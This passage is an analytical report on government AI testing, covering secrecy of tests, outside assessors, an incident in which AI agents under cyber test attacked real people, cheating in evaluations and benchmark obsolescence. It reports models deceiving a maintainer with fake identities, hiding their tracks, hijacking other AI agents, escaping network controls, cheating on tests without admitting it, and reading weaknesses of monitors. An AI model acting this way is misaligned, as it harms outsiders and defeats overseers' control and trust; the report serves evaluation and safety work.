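If the pause on publishing covered every kind of model, it was short. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September. All three models are Chinese, but the reports also gave some information about American models, which CAISI used for comparison.

The reports nevertheless became narrower. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese models' censorship and propaganda, although the administration's AI plan had called for such evaluations. He also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He asked the commerce secretary to explain both changes.

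CAISI still works with American developers, although the public output now suggests that it reports on Chinese open-weight models while the NSA examines American closed ones in secret. Anthropic credits CAISI with testing Fable 5's old and new safeguards in June, and VandeHei reports that companies told both CAISI and the NSA about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. CAISI therefore seems to have lost more of its public reporting than of its access to developers. The lost reports matter more to people outside government, because a hospital or a bank can't use unpublished tests of American models to decide how quickly to improve its defences.

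### American and British testers

The order gives American agencies access to a model before other testers that receive it as trusted partners. If AISI counts as such a partner, it would get a covered model only after those agencies had finished with it. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify, and the British government did not answer Axios's questions. AISI could still get a model directly from a developer under its own agreements. Protect Democracy describes the American access as exclusive, but the order does not use that word.

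Going second would leave AISI less time to test, because when a developer has fixed its release date, every day that American agencies have a model to themselves shortens the period left for everyone else. AISI's testing periods are already short. British testers would also be more likely to find a problem too late for the developer to fix it. The alternative is for both countries to test at once, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and compare what they find.

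AISI still gets some American models early, and it published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the American tests are classified and CAISI writes mostly about Chinese models, such reports have become the main public evidence from any government about the strongest American systems. These reports depend on access that the US government has already interrupted once.

### The arguments about secrecy

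Secret tests are harder to train for, which is why CAISI keeps its PortBench tasks private. Keeping the threshold secret also helps, because a company that knew the exact score at which a model became covered could keep its model's score just below it without making the model much less dangerous.

Publication could also help attackers. A realistic hacking test may contain working exploits or unpatched flaws. Even a table of scores would show criminals which model to steal or jailbreak for a particular kind of attack. The NSA could hardly use its knowledge of foreign intelligence services in a test it had to publish.

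However, nobody outside the process can find its mistakes. Readers know about the inconsistent scores for o1 and the network error in Zero Energy only because the testers published enough detail to reveal them. There is no reason to think classified tests contain fewer errors, and a wrong result could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

The public and outside researchers also learn less. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would know neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result. Protect Democracy adds that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government already tests for the failures they are studying, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap they assume it has covered.

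Secrecy can favour large companies as well. Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that sharing the rules only with the biggest developers would disadvantage smaller and open-source ones. Classification also does not keep the material entirely safe. The Congressional Research Service notes that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems creates a target for attackers.

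The reasons for secrecy justify hiding the tasks, the exploits and perhaps the exact threshold, but they are much weaker for the framework. Publishing the confidentiality agreement or the process for contesting a decision wouldn't help developers train models to cheat on the tests, or help attackers. The signatories accept that the government may withhold some parts, and Protect Democracy isn't asking for the classified benchmarks. The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

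Without revealing any tasks, officials could publish the number of models they had tested and found to be covered, the margin of error, and the procedure for correcting a mistake. CAISI has already published scores from private benchmarks along with the formula it uses to combine them, and AISI reports success rates and costs on ranges that outsiders can't download.

### Outside assessors

In October Mingyan Liu proposed a way to check the NSA's work without making it public, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu's main objection is that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch an error. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres. These are research organisations,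 such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that work for the government under long-term agreements.

The centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity and already work with the agencies involved. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use.

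Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. That is a stronger argument about expense than about delay. If an assessor needed ten days of a 30-day review, the NSA would have 20 left, unless the two worked in parallel. The assessors could instead check the benchmark and the threshold between releases, which would take no time from the review, but they would miss a faulty test of a particular model.

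The centres would also be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA's parent department would choose them and pays for much of their work. How much they added would depend on how free they were to test differently from the NSA. If the NSA and an assessor each missed a dangerous model one time in five, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only one time in 25. If the assessor repeated the NSA's tasks with the same software, it would repeat most of the same errors, and the chance of both missing the model would stay close to one in five.

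Liu also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This would cost much less and reveal nothing about the tests. The need for criteria was clear in June, when the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again before everyone else. According to Protect Democracy, the government did not disclose their names or how it had chosen them.

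## When models under test acted on real systems

On 4 August 2026, AISI itself disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet between 25 and 28 July. This is the institute's most serious known mistake. The attacks failed and AISI found no resulting harm, but they were stopped mainly by alert people rather than technical barriers. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while it tightened its controls.

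### The test and the count

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. They could therefore reach the outside world without breaking out of anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

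AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The 21% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this in another setting. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, chance would produce a split this unfavourable to Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time, but that calculation assumes independent runs.

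The lack of incidents among the other five models is also weak evidence that they don't misbehave. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of its runs would have no incidents in nine runs about 39% of the time.

### What the agents did

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people install. The agent proposed a change to a public open-source project, then used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent appears to have chosen the project because it wrongly identified the project as connected with the task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the software developer Simon Willison (2026)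 described on his blog.

Agents also sent messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. They left instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. This is called agent hijacking. CAISI tests how well models resist it, but here the attacker was an AI agent. One member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

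AISI's security team noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when a general alert flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for three days, and the timeline of the most serious case covers 34.5 hours. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

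### Incidents at the developers

The developers had similar incidents. In July, models OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic found four incidents in its own cyber tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September.

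### Why it happened

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to complete the task and kept looking for a way to do it. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, AISI had also set up the instructions wrongly, so the agent concluded that the task had no solution within its limits. But the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the task.

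OpenAI's figures are better evidence that impossible tasks lead agents to act outside their set limits. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, or 22%. The agents had improvised a message board to share information between runs, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on it were among those 198.

AISI also acknowledged three failings in its set-up. The internet connection was open, there was no live monitoring of the runs, and the instructions didn't forbid using the internet or deceiving people to get a solution. AISI had thought models with alignment training (training to act as people intend) might not need such a rule. Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. Since the filters were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

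He is right that this set-up made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why they happened in some runs while the agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122. An explicit ban would probably have helped, but AISI had already seen models break explicit rules in other cyber tests.

AISI had also had a warning from an earlier test, which it described on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action. A configuration error had made the test impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert. AISI responded by strengthening its own systems, but this did not protect outsiders from an agent with open internet access. AISI later accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved.

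### Whether the model took its targets for simulations

In August AISI could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, clearer signs that a system is real should prevent a repeat, but they would help much less if the model tends to find reasons to continue regardless of what it sees.

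AISI (2026) published the results of a follow-up investigation on 23 October, and a full report came out in November. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe how staff re-created the test in simulation, studied the model's reasoning and asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from several developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

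Anthropic came to a similar view of Mythos 5 from the incident with the malicious package. On 30 July it had described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation after more experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and changed the evidence it was given. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as readily as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies given the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

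The targets in the replications really are simulated, so a model that calls them simulated is correct, even if its reasons are bad. Anthropic is cautious about its own replications for this reason. This concern applies less to the cases in which Mythos 5 attacked even though it stated, when asked, that real people would be harmed. But the model stopped when it had unambiguous evidence, which suggests that its view of the situation had some influence on its actions.

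The evidence best fits a model that put far more weight on completing the task than on the possibility that its targets were real. Even a 10% chance that they were real would have been a good reason to stop, because the attack could have harmed strangers and its only benefit was a solved exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

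Newer models do not consistently behave better. In Anthropic's replication of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

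### Changes to the tests

AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber tests: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing that week. It described this as the first phase of the work.

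Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. AISI also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended route works. It began auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. The checks did not catch the network error in the Zero Energy range in November, although that error exposed nobody outside the range.

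The incidents also led Anthropic to pause external cyber tests of its unreleased models, which it resumed about a month later with stricter safeguards, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). Outside testers must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they can run such models without cyber filters. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more about the July incident.

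AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. Järviniemi and colleagues reported in November that AISI was sharing its transcripts with METR, but no finished review had appeared by early December. Until METR reports on the July test, the main public analyses of AISI's mistakes come from AISI itself. OpenAI's incident was reviewed sooner, with METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research publishing their investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Anthropic has signed an agreement that lets METR examine its transcripts and interview employees.

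*Securing AI testing environments*, published on the Australian government's cyber security website on 12 November, turns similar lessons into general guidance. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, permissions or network access, give agents as few permissions as possible, use login credentials that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards, which is close to what AISI had done. The guidance is addressed mainly to the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which makes sense because leaving the internet open was a judgment about risk rather than a technical fault.

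### Cheating in cyber tests

An agent that attacks a stranger's software project to solve an exercise is also cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published the week before the incident was discovered, defines cheating as using a shortcut or workaround that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, with or without an intention to deceive.

AISI checked five models for cheating in its capture-the-flag tasks, and all of them tried to cheat in some runs. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, which would be 67 of the 475.

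The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influence cheating.

Another AI model searched the transcripts for these attempts. AISI refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that staff had found by hand. The monitor can still miss attempts, so the published rates are lower bounds.

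Asking the models whether they had cheated could not replace monitoring, because they didn't consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

American testers have had the same problem. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a tool CAISI built to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating.

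### How cheating distorts a score

A model that finds the flag online usually gets the same credit from the scoring program as one that breaks into the target, so its score overstates its hacking ability.

Removing the cheating doesn't fully repair the score. Suppose a model has 100 runs, solves the task legitimately in 40, and cheats in another 14. If all 14 cheats succeed and nobody notices, the score is 54%. If the testers count them as failures, it is 40%. But with the shortcuts closed, the model might have solved some of those 14 properly. In general, if H is the number of legitimate solves, C the number of other runs in which the model cheated, and N the total number of runs,

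H / N ≤ success rate without shortcuts ≤ (H + C) / N.

The range in this example is 14 points wide, about what GPT-5.4's rate of cheating could produce. This is wider than the nine-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 on CAISI's capture-the-flag test, so two models that cheat at different rates could be ranked in the wrong order. Testers can narrow the range by closing the shortcut and repeating the affected runs, but this takes time, and they may have only a few days with an unreleased model.

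Undetected cheating distorts scores most on the hardest tasks. Four undetected cheats in 100 runs would raise a score only slightly if it went from 60% to 64%, but would triple it if it went from 2% to 6%. Claims that a model is the first to solve a task often depend on one or two successes, so a single unnoticed shortcut could make such a claim false.

Cheating can also make a model look weaker than it is. An agent that uses much of its token budget looking for a shortcut has less left for the task. Some cheating, such as breaking into the testing software, takes hacking skill. Testers are right not to count it as a solution, but they would underestimate the model if they ignored it.

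AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in them. These reviews are a safeguard, but reviewers may fail to recognise some cheating. AISI says that cheating "significantly affected" METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that pressure to test quickly may leave evaluators too little time for these checks.

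### Realism and containment

Testers have good reason to give models internet access. Human attackers look up manuals and download tools, and a model without them might fail for reasons that wouldn't apply in a real attack. AISI wants to keep some of this realism while limiting what an agent can reach.

Partial internet access is also risky. In some of its tests, OpenAI had cut off the internet but let the models install software through an internal service that was connected to it. The models found ways to send requests through that service. Any permitted connection therefore has to withstand attack by the model under test, and the models that do well on hacking tests are good at such attacks.

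Testers can allow an agent more access if a live monitor judges its actions and not only its explanations. When Anthropic ran its monitors on the records of its incidents, the new ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Cyber tests are difficult even for a good monitor, because it must distinguish breaking into an assigned machine from breaking into another one, which is a crime. A monitor that blocks too much legitimate hacking will lower the model's score.

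Testers' instructions to the model also matter. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to discount signs that they did. Telling a model this may encourage it to show everything it can do, but it also makes the model less cautious, and that caution is the last protection if the containment fails. A clear list of permitted targets would be safer, but none of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents included one.

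When realism and containment conflict, containment should usually come first. A restricted test may underestimate a model, but testers can disclose the restriction and allow for it when they interpret the score. An unrestricted test puts the risk on people who never agreed to take part, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive. Tests can still be informative under tighter controls. AISI had such controls in place by November, when it got a clear result for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

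## Why test suites go out of date and how they are revised

Tighter controls made AISI's cyber tests safer to run, but the tests still go out of date. In 2025 CAISI's standard hacking tests included the public benchmarks Cybench and CVE-Bench. By July 2026 CAISI listed both as historical. Some tests stop being informative because models score too high or can access the answers. Others become outdated when testers change how they run the models, new attacks emerge, safeguards change or people use the models for different things.

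### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score too high on it to be told apart. In NIST's results from December 2025, one test was close to saturation and another still showed a large gap between models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8% and the older DeepSeek R1 scored 87.5%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek R1 scored 16.7%.

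A model that passes every task can't be placed precisely on an ability scale. The formula CAISI used for GLM-5.2 estimates ability from a model's mix of successes and failures. If the model never fails, a higher ability always fits the results better, so the best estimate is infinite.

A test still gives a minimum estimate of a model's ability when the model passes every task. Suppose a model passes all of 40 equally hard tasks. If its true success rate on such tasks were below about 93%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the model is therefore probably at least 440 points above the tasks. It could also be 1,000 points above them, but measuring that would require harder tasks.

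Precision falls well before a model reaches 100%. For n equally hard tasks that a model passes with probability p, the standard error of its ability is roughly

174 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) points.

With 40 tasks, this is 55 points for a model that passes half of them, 126 points for one that passes 95% and 276 points for one that passes 99%. Tasks that a model passes about half the time are the most informative.

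Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the last quarter of 2025, Armadin considered these tests "totally saturated".

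NIST's figures from that December don't look saturated, since the best scores were 73.5% on Cybench and 66.7% on CVE-Bench. Both accounts could be right, because Armadin used additional training and human expertise, while CAISI tests models as their developers supply them. A test can be useless for measuring what a skilled team could achieve and still distinguish between the models that most people use. Armadin also sells AI red-teaming, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary tests are inadequate.

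### Contamination

Contamination usually means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. A model can also find the answer during the test, even when the test is newer than the model. CAISI calls this solution contamination. It found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution accidentally left in a configuration file, and it also describes agents searching for Cybench flags and walkthroughs. On the bug-fixing test SWE-Bench Verified, a project's version history can reveal the fix.

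Testers can delete a leaked file or block a website and run the task again, but they can't remove a solution from the training data of someone else's model. Any model trained after a public test's release may therefore have been trained on its solutions. This contamination is also harder to notice than saturation, which produces scores near 100%, because a contaminated test can still produce a plausible score such as 60%.

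### Better elicitation

Elicitation improves over time, so the same model can score higher on the same test a few months later. Claude Opus 4.6 got about six steps further on The Last Ones with ten times as many tokens. Comparing old scores from a weak set-up with new scores from a strong one will therefore exaggerate progress.

AISI dealt with this when it compared open-weight and closed models in the summer of 2026. It first used 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks, so that it could compare the results with earlier ones, and kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the estimated gap of four to five months on these tasks doesn't seem to depend on the old settings.

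CAISI sets its token limits in what it calls weighted tokens. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 23% of a token, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 2%. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 600,000 new ones, but rereads its notes so often that it reads 20 million in total. It has used 938,000 weighted tokens, just under CAISI's limit of a million for capture-the-flag tasks. An attempt can therefore involve far more than a million actual tokens, and the limit can't be compared directly with AISI's.

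Differences in set-up also make it hard to compare different testers' scores. For *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran ExploitBench with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and credited the model with every flag it captured in any of three rounds. CAISI used its own version of the test, with a different agent. A model with a 40% chance of capturing a flag in one round has a 78% chance of capturing it at least once in three, if the rounds are independent. Z.ai's scores therefore shouldn't be ranked against CAISI's.

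### New attacks and changed safeguards

A fixed set of jailbreaks becomes easier to withstand once developers have trained their models against it, while attackers invent new ones. A good score on an old test can therefore become less reassuring even if it stays the same or improves. For example, none of the 31 public attacks in CAISI's test hijacked GLM-5.2, but that shows little about how well the model would resist later attacks.

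NIST also has to revise its catalogue of known kinds of attack on AI systems. In November 2026 it released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately (NIST, 2026). It is taking comments on the draft until 18 December.

A change in safeguards can make a test result obsolete even if the model stays the same. After Anthropic added a new filter to Claude Fable 5, tests from before the June shutdown no longer described the product that customers got in July. With open-weight models, the problem is more often that people assume a result still holds for the next version. GLM-5.2 had refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen its safeguards. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. None of the techniques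 worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

The figures from Fasano and colleagues show why neither an older model's results nor a developer's announcement can replace a new test, but they don't show that GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse than GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they ran different tests from CAISI's.

### From chat to agents

Many safeguard tests date from when people mainly used AI models to answer questions. An agent can also do harm by acting, and a model's chat answers are a poor guide to what it will do with tools. For example, GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious questions but worked on every exploit task CAISI gave it.

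The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science held a joint exercise to study how to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which involved institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, together with the European Commission. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's AISI led those on cybersecurity. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, and the models' scores were secondary.

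The fraud and leak tests used 158 tasks, 79 for each risk. Few public tests for agents existed, so the organisers adapted some tasks from tests of chat models. A question such as "how can I do this" became the instruction "do this for me", and the agent got tools to carry it out. Kenya wrote ten new tasks. The institutes tested two models on all the tasks in English and eight other languages, including French and Telugu. Both people and two other models judged the results.

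The organisers had to define a safe result differently for different tasks, because if every refusal counted as safe, an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. An agent passes if it refuses a request to commit fraud, but fails if it refuses a harmless request. It fails even if it was trying to avoid malicious instructions hidden in a file, because it should have ignored those instructions and done the work.

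The tools were simulated and had no effect outside the test. This made the exercise less realistic but prevented real harm. AISI's incident in July 2026 later drew much more attention to this trade-off. Some of the original tests used a language model to simulate the tools. The institutes replaced it with fixed code because the model's answers varied, which would have made results in different languages hard to compare.

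One weakness is that the pass rate mixes safety with competence, so a less competent agent can look more dangerous than it is. The rate is the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks, apparently including those where a technical failure made the result impossible to judge. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and has technical failures on the other 20, its pass rate is 60%, even though it behaved safely in 75% of the tasks that could be judged.

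The check on the judge models also has a weakness. It measures how often their verdicts on whether an agent passed differ from those of human reviewers, but the reviewers could see the models' verdicts while making their own. This probably made the verdicts more similar, so the real rate of disagreement may be higher. A blind review of even a sample would show how much higher. The network used two judge models because of what it learned from its previous exercise, which had used one.

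### The turnover of CAISI's cyber tests

CAISI assessed three DeepSeek models in September 2025 using 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. They included Cybench and CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) described Cybench that October as widely adopted by AI companies.

| Assessment | Cyber tests with published scores | Best result |
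|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cybench | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| | CVE-Bench | 66.7% (Opus 4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | CTF-Archive Diamond | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | CTF-Archive Diamond | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| | ExploitBench | 57.2% (Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with AISI | ExploitBench | full exploits on 20 of 41 flaws (average of leading models) |
| | The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 steps (average of leading models) |

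Cybench and CVE-Bench went from current to historical in five to seven months. CAISI hasn't said why, but saturation is a likely reason. In May CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5 and put it 460 points below GPT-5.5. If Cybench's tasks were all equally hard and overall ability predicted success on them, a model 460 points above GPT-5 would solve about 97% of them. The real figure is probably lower, because the hardest tasks stay unsolved longer. Contamination was also a good reason to stop treating the two benchmarks as current.

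Of the replacement tests, CTF-Archive Diamond is a harder set of the same kind of puzzle used in the old tests, while ExploitBench changes the scoring by giving partial credit. A model that never finishes an exploit can therefore still score higher than weaker models, which makes ExploitBench useful over a wider range of ability than a pass-or-fail test with the same tasks.

CTF-Archive Diamond and ExploitBench are both unlikely to last long. GPT-5.5's score on CTF-Archive Diamond is already close to what GPT-5 scored on Cybench when CAISI was about to replace Cybench. In Anthropic's own tests in June, Claude Mythos 5 captured 78% of the flags on ExploitBench. Both tests are also public, so future models may have seen the challenges or discussions of them in training.

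### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Cybench and CVE-Bench still affect CAISI's results. They were among six historical benchmarks in the set of 15 behind its overall scale in July. The other four historical ones were the software test Breakpoint and three knowledge tests: MMLU-Pro, its multilingual relative MMMLU, and Humanity's Last Exam. CAISI keeps the results from all six because they connect older models to newer ones.

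Models that have been run on both tests connect the old test to the new one. Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks in the old test and 10% of those in the new one. Its odds of success fall from 1:1 to 1:9, so the new tasks are about 380 points harder. Model B, which came out later and was run only on the new test, solves half of its tasks. B is therefore about 380 points more capable than A and should solve about 90% of the old test.

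This depends on accurate results for the models that took both tests. If leaked answers had raised A's score on the old test from 50% to 60%, the new tasks would seem about 450 points harder than the old ones instead of 380. B would then look 70 points too strong compared with models that had taken only the old test. The comparison between B and A would be distorted only if other models had also taken both tests. Having many models take both tests limits the error from one inaccurate result, but doesn't help if the same leak affected most of them.

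The scale also depends on the old and new tests measuring the same ability. But CAISI replaced puzzles partly with exploit development, and models rank differently on the two, so some of the movement in the cyber trend may come from the change in tests. If Anthropic or OpenAI renewed CAISI's access to a few old models, CAISI could run them on ExploitBench to find out how much of the movement does.

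### Ways of revising a test

Testers can respond to saturation by writing harder tasks. The security company Irregular uses 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The ten it did not complete leave room to measure better models. But a single completion can be luck, so testers will also need to report success rates as more models finish the scenarios.

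Slater suggests measuring how much effort or money an attack takes, as well as whether it succeeds. This measure still shows differences between models after they all pass, as it did for the two that beat Zero Energy.

Faults in harder tasks are more likely to go unnoticed, because a task that no model solves could be either difficult or broken. If five tasks in a set of 100 are impossible, no model can score above 95%, and testers may keep waiting for progress that cannot happen. Impossible tasks can also lead agents to cheat. Someone therefore has to solve each task by the intended route before it is used, and check it again whenever the software around it changes. The joint exercise's cyber report has an appendix on bugs in the exercise's virtual machines.

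Private or newly written tasks protect against contamination, at least for a while. How long depends partly on where the model runs. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so its private tasks stay there. To test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it uses cloud services and has to send the tasks to computers it doesn't control. Contracts can forbid anyone to keep the tasks or train on them, but outsiders can't verify compliance. The ARC Prize Foundation calls one of its sets of reasoning puzzles "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen them.

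In tests of safeguards and hijacking, a program or a person can adapt the attacks to each model. This prevents models from doing well just because they were trained on a fixed list of attacks, but it also means that every model faces a different test. To make the results comparable, CAISI counts the candidate attacks the program tries and shows how the best success rate found so far rises with that number. The comparison is fair only if the program is equally good at attacking every model.

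Safeguards need a new test after every significant update. It is worth testing the old version alongside the new one, as CAISI did with Fable 5, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a better result comes from the new filter or from a weaker attack.

Testers read transcripts to find leaked answers, broken tasks and models that gave up for reasons unrelated to their ability, because the score alone doesn't reveal these problems.

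### NIST's guidance and test platform

NIST is drafting several non-binding guides to this work. AI 800-1 covers how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. Its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, appeared in 2024. Responses included *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter from SIIA, a trade association with nearly 400 member companies. A second draft followed in January 2025. AI 800-2 covers benchmarks that a program can run and score automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for comments on the first draft. NIST's list of the centre's news shows no final version of either guide, so both are apparently still drafts.

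A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its expected accuracy on a wider population of similar ones, according to ExecutiveGov. Testers can measure the first very precisely by running the same questions many times, but this helps much less with the second, because the set may happen to be easier or harder than others like it.

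CAISI gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. That standard error matches a calculation that treats all 1,968 flags, from three runs at each of 41 vulnerabilities, as independent observations. The standard errors for the other three models match it too. But the flags are not independent, since a model that can't trigger a bug won't capture the later flags for it either. If the score is used to estimate how well GLM-5.2 would do on similar browser flaws, the standard error could be as large as six points, because the test covers only 41 vulnerabilities. Even for repeat runs of the same tasks, 0.9 points is probably too small, so the rise in GLM-5.2's score to 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment may have been chance.

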